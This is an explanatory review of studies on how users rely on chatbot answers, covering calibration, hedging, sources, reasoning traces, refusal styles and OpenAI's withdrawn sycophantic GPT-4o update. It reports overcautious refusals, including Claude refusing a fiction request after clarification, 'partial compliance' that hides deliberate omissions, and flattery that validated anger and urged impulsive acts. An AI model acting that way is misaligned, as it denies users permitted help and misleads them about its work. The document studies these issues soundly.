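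Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for the missing answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot could move beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose chatbot had argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot more informative and reported greater trust in AI than people whose chatbot had argued against it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, so late feedback can still work, but users don't ordinarily receive such corrections.

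Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. He argues that people will come to trust models less if the models fill up with made-up facts. The experiments support him where people can see the failures, but trust could stay high for a long time on questions where they can't.

### How far the results reach

The questions were unusually tricky. Participants got about half of them right, no better than chance, and many of the questions have an answer that seems obvious but is false. Participants were also not supposed to look anything up. In everyday use, people know more about some of their questions and can check the rest, so neither 48% nor 89% is an estimate of how often a bad chatbot would mislead them. The reason for the failure, that people cannot learn from errors they never find out about, probably applies to everyday use too.

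A second doubt concerns the instructions to argue for one side. Ordinary assistants aren't told to deceive, and Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But people also accept wrong answers from a model that hasn't been told to deceive them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong by itself. In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of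 100. The study shows how people treat wrong answers but not how often they meet them, because the questions were chosen for the model to fail and some stronger models got most of them right.

Jones and colleagues also did not pay people for correct answers, and people might take more care when mistakes cost them money. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people consulted the model a little less often and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. That was still below the 33% scored by people who had the same incentive and no model.

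Payment and feedback together did more to help people reject wrong answers in an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), which gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was wrong on some of them. Among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, 20% rejected it under ordinary conditions, compared with 42% when they received a reward for accuracy and immediate feedback on each puzzle. People given the reward and feedback also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were telling good answers from bad rather than losing trust in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and most people still accepted the wrong answers even with both.

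The samples are a larger limitation. Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The older online participants in Experiment 4 also learned from feedback, but that experiment had no group without it, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback rests on the students. The underlying deference may be wider. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), from UC Merced, describes research in which about two thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong.

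Finally, each participant had only five conversations, which in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The experiments compared giving participants an authoritative answer after every conversation with giving them none, but most users get something in between. Someone who uses an assistant for a year will discover some of its errors by accident, when a recipe fails or a colleague spots a wrong date. Nobody has shown how much of this scattered, unreliable feedback people need before they adjust.

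## How confident wording misleads users

Users who never find out whether an answer was right have to judge it largely by how it reads. The wording is a poor guide because a chatbot can state a guess as firmly as a fact it almost never gets wrong. Researchers have measured how much the wording misleads people, and have tried adding expressions of doubt, sources or the model's reasoning. Some of these additions help people reject wrong answers, while others only make them accept more or fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

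### The calibration gap

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. These probabilities can show how likely the model is to be right, but users don't normally see them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that when large models chose between lettered options, the probability they gave an option was usually close to how often options with that probability were correct.

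In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with what people concluded from the models' text. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to 100%. If a model gave 46% to C and less to each of the others, its answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For short-answer trivia questions, a version of GPT-4o answered and then judged whether its answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true".

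Next, 122 people read the questions with the models' default explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They consistently overestimated the models' accuracy, which was only 50% to 63% because the researchers had picked questions across a wide range of model confidence.

To compare people with models, the researchers used expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, measured how far each group's average confidence was from the share of answers that were right, and averaged these distances, giving larger groups more weight:

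error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *a*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, *c* is the group's average confidence, and *a* is the share of its answers that are right. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a user estimates from the text alone how likely each answer is to be right.

| Whose confidence | Answers in group | Average confidence | Actually right | Distance |
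|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Model | 50 | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| User | 20 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| User | 80 | 90% | 62.5% | 27.5 points |

The model's error is (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 6) = 5 points. The user's error is (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 27.5) = 25 points. The calibration gap, the difference between the two, is 20 points. In the real experiments with GPT-3.5, people's error was about 29 points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well.

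In the example, a user who estimated 60% for every answer would have a calibration error of zero but could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did not reach readers.

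Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. The researchers gave another 179 people explanations of different lengths. With GPT-3.5, for example, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after giving its answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer, even if the answer was doubtful.

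The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones are right more often, so the size of the gap may have changed. But better accuracy does not by itself make the remaining errors sound less confident. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) still describes miscalibration as a common cause of many kinds of failure, and argues that developers should make calibration a main target in training and evaluation. It adds that the problem extends to assistants that carry out tasks, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their results or ask for help.

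### Saying "I'm not sure"

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to express doubt, and people do respond to it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Small differences in wording also had large effects. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", a difference few writers would intend.

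These figures show only that doubt lowers acceptance and certainty raises it. To find out whether doubt helps, researchers have to look at right and wrong answers separately, or at least measure how often people end up right, as *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) did. Its 404 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only plain answers. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third group saw impersonal versions such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

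| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
| First-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

When the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and were more accurate. Impersonal doubt shifted both in the same direction, but the differences from plain answers were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people who saw first-person doubt accepted about 52% of wrong answers, compared with 67% for those who saw no doubt, and that both groups accepted right answers about equally often.

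The researchers attached the doubts to randomly chosen answers, so people could not tell from the wording which answers were wrong. The doubts probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the plain ones. They were about equally accurate on both, which suggests that the doubts made them more careful with the system as a whole. Someone who can't look anything up would benefit less from random doubts, and might accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

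The group without the AI did as well as any and took less time, because an assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than an ordinary search. People who saw the assistant express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it (2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for plain answers). A company that judges its wording by how much users like it could therefore remove the expressions of doubt that made users more accurate.

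### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

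| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Effect compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | Raised acceptance of both |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | Helped people reject wrong answers |
| Both | 80% | 77% | Mainly raised acceptance of right answers |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made this worse, since a model can write a plausible case for either side. Only adding sources clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When a wrong answer came with sources, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so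 reading the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that cited irrelevant or invented pages would reassure people who don't open links just as much. This is a serious risk, given the earlier finding that people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of quality.

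Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation, so noticing a contradiction seems mostly to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. None of the right answers had contradictory explanations, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would lead people to reject right answers too.

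### Visible reasoning

Many assistants now show part or a summary of the text the model generates before it answers, often called a reasoning trace. The trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like a way to inspect how the model got there.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces using problems from India's engineering entrance exams. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

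| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures fit this conclusion for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both kinds of answer, but fit it less well for traces. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while summaries slightly raised the first and slightly lowered the second. With 25 people in each group, however, each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, and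 chance could easily produce a difference of seven points. Arguments for and against are a promising way to help people reject wrong answers, but this experiment is too small to establish that they work.

Larger experiments give less reason to expect reasoning traces to help users. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in law school admission tests. Summaries of the assistant's reasoning raised trust in it but did not improve people's results, and full traces made results worse. People greatly overestimated how well they had done, whether or not they saw the reasoning. The researchers suggest that assistants should first ask users for their own reasoning.

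Seeing an AI's reasoning can lead people to neglect relevant information that they have and the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned about a relevant factor, personality fit, that the AI had not taken into account. They agreed with the AI 77% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81% when they saw brief reasoning. Longer reasoning made almost no further difference.

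People might still use reasoning to catch mistakes, if they notice flaws in it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions correctly answered "no", but the flawed reasoning placed Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They noticed something was wrong, but if the other answers were also correct, as in this example, their suspicion led them to reject more right answers. The experiment therefore does not show that flawed reasoning helps people reject wrong answers.

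Sun and colleagues also added a sentence about how certain the model was of its reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% without the sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. The sentence was unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, so it could only raise or lower acceptance regardless of that quality. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or when the user pressed a button.

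A confident tone can do harm that trust ratings don't reveal. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted omissions, contradictions and false details into a model's reasoning about moral situations and showed the reasoning to 800 people. A confident tone made people check the reasoning less carefully, although their agreement with the model and their stated trust hardly changed. People also tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

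### Matching the wording to the odds

Expressing doubt at random can encourage users to check answers, but expressing it about the answers most likely to be wrong should help more. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation, using data from their second experiment, in which people saw answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. Wording that matches the model's confidence can help users decide when to check an answer, but they still need another source to check it against.

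*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such wording automatically. The method can start from several measures of confidence, and the one that worked best uses agreement between repeated answers. If someone asks a chatbot when a treaty came into force, for example, this measure depends on how consistently the chatbot gives the same date.

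1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the method groups together answers with the same meaning. If 14 of them say 1871, the starting confidence in 1871 is 14/20, or 70%.
2. The method corrects this figure using earlier questions with known answers. The formula is *p*′ = σ(*w* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*), where *p* is the starting confidence and σ turns the result back into a probability. The earlier questions determine *w* and *b*. If the model is usually overconfident, they might be 1 and −0.85, which would lower 70% to 50% and 90% to 79%.
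3. The method looks up the corrected figure in a list of hedging phrases. Three small language models have already rated how confident each phrase makes a statement sound, and the method picks the five phrases whose ratings fit best, taking into account how much the ratings vary.
4. Another model rewrites the original answer with these phrases as a guide. "The treaty came into force in 1871" might become "It could be that the treaty came into force in 1871".

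Yeh and colleagues tried the method on five openly available models and three sets of questions. When they made and tested the correction on the same kind of question, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. The error also fell when they made the correction with one set of questions and tested it on another. The method did better than telling a model to express uncertainty.

No human readers took part in this test. The same three models rated the phrases and judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so the method may partly have learned to produce wording that suits those models. The researchers did check the models against human ratings of similar language, but the large difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" in the earlier study shows how easily a phrase can sound stronger or weaker to people than intended. The test also didn't measure whether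 the new wording helps anyone reject a wrong answer.

Generating 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute, and agreement between them is an imperfect sign of accuracy. If the model has learned a false date for the treaty, it may give that date all 20 times. The correction in the second step is based on how often the model is wrong overall, so this answer would get the same correction as any other with the same agreement, and the user would read a false date stated confidently.

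## Refusals that blame the user

A refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of what a person asked for. Developers train assistants to refuse because some people ask for help with crimes. An assistant usually can't check who is asking or why, so it also refuses some people with harmless reasons. These people have to work out whether the assistant lacks the knowledge, is following a company rule or has taken them for a wrongdoer.

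### Five replies to one question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how people react to different kinds of refusal. They used 20 requests that look neutral and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. One request was "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" In the benign version, the person is helping a relative recover family messages and photos deleted by accident. In the malicious version, they want to expose someone else's private conversations.

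In the study, 480 people in the United States each put two requests, one with each motive, to each of four chatbots. They rated every reply, giving 3,840 judgements. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and each was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The replies in this table are invented but follow the study's definitions.

| Kind of reply | Reply to the question about deleted messages |
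|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because it could expose someone's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can suggest ways to back up a phone." |
| Partial compliance | "Recovery is sometimes possible, depending on the phone and how much time has passed. Backups often play a part." |
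| Full compliance | "On an iPhone, look in the Recently Deleted folder in Messages. If they aren't there, restore a backup made before the deletion." |

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it. The next table shows how many points each kind of refusal scored above or below full compliance.

| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
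|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did 59% to 84% less harm than a flat refusal across these five measures and two others (willingness to use the chatbot again and feeling disturbed). Explaining or redirecting also helped, but usually much less. An earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), likewise found that users found brief denials without a reason especially frustrating.

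Participants objected more to a flat refusal when the user's motive was harmless than when it was malicious. When the coefficients published by Zheng and colleagues are added up for each combination of motive and reply, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points for harmless motives and 3.0 for malicious ones. It lowered ratings of ethical appropriateness by 3.1 and 1.7 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive hardly mattered, which is true on average. But they also report that refusals were received worse when the motive was malicious, because they interpret some coefficients without including a separate penalty that applied whenever a chatbot refused a harmless request.

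### The reasons models give

When a model refuses, its explanation can place responsibility on the assistant, the company or the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 replies. They checked the labels against human coding. The models refused 77% of the time and complied fully or partly 21% of the time. A safety filter blocked most of the remaining requests, so the model never replied. The examples below are invented.

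| Stated reason | Where it places responsibility | Example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unclear | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Inability | The assistant's own limits | "I don't have access to those records." | 1% |
| Policy | The developer's rules | "My safety rules don't let me answer this." | 6% |
| Ethics | The request itself | "Doing that would put people in danger." | 70% |

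Users respond differently depending on the reason for a refusal. If they believe the assistant is unable to help, they may try a better one. If it cites a policy, they can argue with the company, and if it gives an ethical reason, they may end up defending themselves. When the assistant only says "I can't", users can't tell which of these reasons applies.

Li and colleagues counted both rebukes and plain warnings that something is dangerous or illegal as ethical reasons, so a refusal that gives an ethical reason doesn't necessarily accuse the user. They measured condemnation separately, counting only refusals that explicitly presented the requested act or the user's intention as wrong. Their figures for each model imply that about 62% of all refusals did this. The rate was 4% for GPT-4o, 61% for GPT-5.3, 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

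GPT-4o condemned so little partly because 92% of its refusals gave no reason. It also apologised in 94% of them, whereas GPT-5.3 apologised in 4%. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that they tended to open with an apology and then instruct users on what is "important" and "not appropriate". The newer models that Li and colleagues tested mostly leave out the apology but still give the moral instruction.

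Every prompt in the study was harmful, so these figures don't measure how often assistants condemn innocent people. Condemnation may be fair when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but it is harder to defend in replies about suicide and self-harm, where around 40% of refusals condemned the request. People who ask about these subjects may already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

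A sympathetic refusal can also imply that the user is dangerous. Asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested a mental health professional for anyone having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues coded this as empathy, but a crime novelist might take it to mean that they have a mental health problem. The study analysed only the models' words, so it can't show whether users felt blamed.

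### When the assistant misreads intent

Some users feel blamed when a chatbot refuses a request. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, and kept refusing after Grush explained that the project was fiction. It seemed to Grush that Claude suspected manipulation. Grush then entered the same prompts in a new conversation, and Claude went along with the story without comment.

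A language model's output is partly random, so the same borderline request can succeed once and fail the next time. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the request, but the user may take it as a considered judgment. Inconsistency also stops users from learning where the limits are, so they can't plan around them as they could with a strict rule, even one they disliked.

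Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened Claude's safeguards after the US government objected to Claude Fable 5, but offers no direct evidence. In the article's poll, which received 168 votes, 36% of voters chose the view that Claude had become "way too preachy", 14% reported a problem only once or twice, and 39% reported none. People who read a complaint about Claude may be unusually likely to agree with it, so the poll shows that other users have had Grush's experience but not how common it is.

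Assistants can also misjudge people who have good reason to break a rule. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* reports that models often treat rule-breaking as suspect without properly considering whether the rule is unjust, absurd or unfairly applied. Someone trying to get round an absurd requirement may receive the same refusal as someone trying to commit fraud.

### Doubting a claim without refusing

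An assistant that is unsure about a user's story has options besides believing it and refusing to help. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studied how far models trust their users. Trust here means acting on a claim the model cannot verify, without assuming that the model feels anything.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each ending in two possible replies. Both replies help with the request, but only one relies on the user's word. In one conversation, a user asks how tightly to fasten some engine bolts, then rejects the standard figure of 13 newton-metres and says the manufacturer has sent an update giving 18. The trusting reply tells the user to use 18. To guard against a mistake, the distrustful reply recommends 18 if the updated sheet confirms it and 13 otherwise, without accusing anyone of lying.

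Lasnier and colleagues then used these pairs to adjust trust inside six openly available models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers learned a second list, *v*, for each layer and added a multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

They trained *v* so that a positive α makes the trusting reply more likely and a negative α makes the distrustful reply more likely. The models' replies to new conversations changed in the expected direction.

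Lower trust also made models less likely to carry out harmful tasks. On a test of user requests for harmful multi-step tasks, setting α to −2 reduced Llama 3.1 70B's harmful score from 25.5% to 11.2%. Most models did only slightly worse on harmless tasks at −1, but the loss was larger at −2. Lasnier and colleagues warn that strong adjustment can make assistants overcautious.

The experiment shows that an assistant's doubts about a user can be separated from a refusal to help. For the question about deleted messages, an assistant could explain how to restore a backup on the user's own phone, or on a relative's with permission, and leave out ways of getting into a locked device. The experiment doesn't show how much popular assistants distrust their users, or whether users would take offence at a conditional reply.

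### The refusal that users may not notice

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a model for future assistants, and their ratings seem to support this. But they defined it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The reply could not include any statement that the assistant was refusing or leaving something out. They describe the effect as an illusion of compliance.

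If the person with the relative's phone gets the vague reply about backups, they may conclude that nobody can say more without examining the phone, and give up on messages they could have recovered in five minutes. A flat refusal would have annoyed them, but they would have known to ask someone else. The study could not capture this harm because participants were playing a part, with no messages to lose, and gave their ratings immediately, with no later chance to find out what the chatbot had left out.

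Participants rated how transparent each reply seemed about its decisions on what to disclose. Partial compliance scored 0.94 points below a full answer, and an openly explained refusal scored 1.10 points below, so the reply that concealed its decision seemed at least as transparent as the one that announced it. Participants did notice something missing from partial compliance, which they rated 1.34 points below a full answer on compliance, but a thin answer doesn't reveal that the omission was deliberate.

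Satisfaction is a poor guide to honesty in other kinds of refusal too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. These refusals concerned a lack of knowledge, not safety, but they also show that training an assistant to maximise immediate satisfaction may teach it to hide what it can't or won't provide.

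No published rating measures how people feel about partial compliance once they discover it. A fair test would give people a practical task, let some of them learn that the chatbot had held back, and measure whether they still relied on it. Under Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' account of honesty, a concealed omission is a failure even if every sentence is true. Users who discover one may also start to doubt complete answers, because they can no longer assume that a brief reply is the best the assistant can do.

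Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, the programs that score replies during training, often gave partial compliance their lowest scores. The researchers interpret this as a failure to reflect what users want, but it could equally be a sensible penalty for evasive answers.

### Partial help that names the gap

An assistant can help with part of a request and say what it left out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to phrasing. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions for an electrical circuit to ignite fireworks when the request sounded technical, but flatly refused when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious.

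The newer method scores the reply instead. The model learns to answer fully, to give general guidance without dangerous detail, or to refuse with a reason and an alternative. During training, each reply gets a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose full instructions for the circuit score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and safe advice scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the safe advice.

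GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request first listed what it would not provide, including electrical currents, battery types and misfire calculations. It then directed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. A professional reading it would know what was missing and where to get it.

OpenAI also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%, and rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, against 85% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways, but a comparison of two versions that differed only in safety training gave similar results, with 53% against 30% for helpfulness and 90% against 87% for safety. However, the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests, and the study did not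 measure trust.

Safe completions do not always disclose their limits, either. The helpfulness score gives credit for transparent refusals, but the description of the middle option, general guidance, does not require the model to mention what it has left out, so a vague overview without that disclosure could still earn a good reward. Such an answer would be hard to distinguish from the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested.

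Anthropic's guidance for Claude is stricter on this point. In January 2026, the company published a new "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, approvingly quotes a passage under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude may keep its reasons private, but it should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Anthropic did not always hold its own products to that standard, as the later section on Claude Fable 5 explains.

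Users may be less satisfied when a chatbot is open about withholding part of an answer. Among the replies Zheng and colleagues tested, redirection came closest to this kind of open partial help. It lowered satisfaction by 2.74 points, compared with 1.41 for partial compliance. But redirection offered related information instead of an answer, whereas open partial help would answer part of the question. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from admitting the refusal and how much from being less useful.

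### The case for a firm refusal

An assistant can't rely on users' preferences to decide what to withhold. By the same calculation from the published coefficients, participants with a malicious motive were 3.0 points more satisfied with full compliance than with a flat refusal, and 1.3 points more than with partial compliance. They also rated full compliance as more ethically appropriate than any kind of refusal, so an assistant trained only on such ratings would help people it ought to stop.

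This doesn't mean that the public wants chatbots to assist criminals, because the participants were playing a role and most of the answers were harmless in themselves. In one malicious scenario, someone asks how vaccines work in order to write a misleading speech. Participants may have seen nothing wrong with a chatbot explaining vaccines, whatever the user planned to do with the explanation.

The more dangerous a request is, the less partial help an assistant can safely give. People can disguise their purpose, begin with general questions and gradually ask for the details they need. OpenAI's policy is to refuse outright when someone states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. Zheng and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results can't show whether partial compliance would remain safe if someone kept asking.

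A firm refusal can state the limit and the reason for it without blaming the user or speculating about their character. OpenAI's policy calls for courtesy even when the user's harmful intention is explicit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

But better wording doesn't always help. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. If the same holds for safety refusals, an assistant that often turns away harmless requests can't make up for it by explaining its refusals more politely.

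## The flattering assistant

Users can tell when an assistant refuses a request, but flattery is harder to recognise because it is pleasant. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it pleases users with agreement or praise at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that they complained within days, and the company withdrew it. In experiments with milder flattery, however, people trusted the flattering chatbot more than a critical one and thought it just as objective.

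### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected a subtle change and made no announcement. OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Many users noticed the flattery. One post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. The post described this as "manipulation" rather than "refinement". Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on his blog, that several journalists had contacted him about the story by 30 April.

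OpenAI had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The cause lay in training, where OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, on 2 May, it said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

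An invented example shows how this can happen even when nobody wants a flatterer. Someone shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and user approval the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. If each makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

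OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None among the launch checks |

OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal that the flattery was a problem, because OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result. Averages over many users can also hide a minority who find the flattery disturbing.

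In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test updates before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy, announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. This last promise most directly addresses what went wrong. Long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard because people who never discover that the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it.

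### Agreement with and without praise

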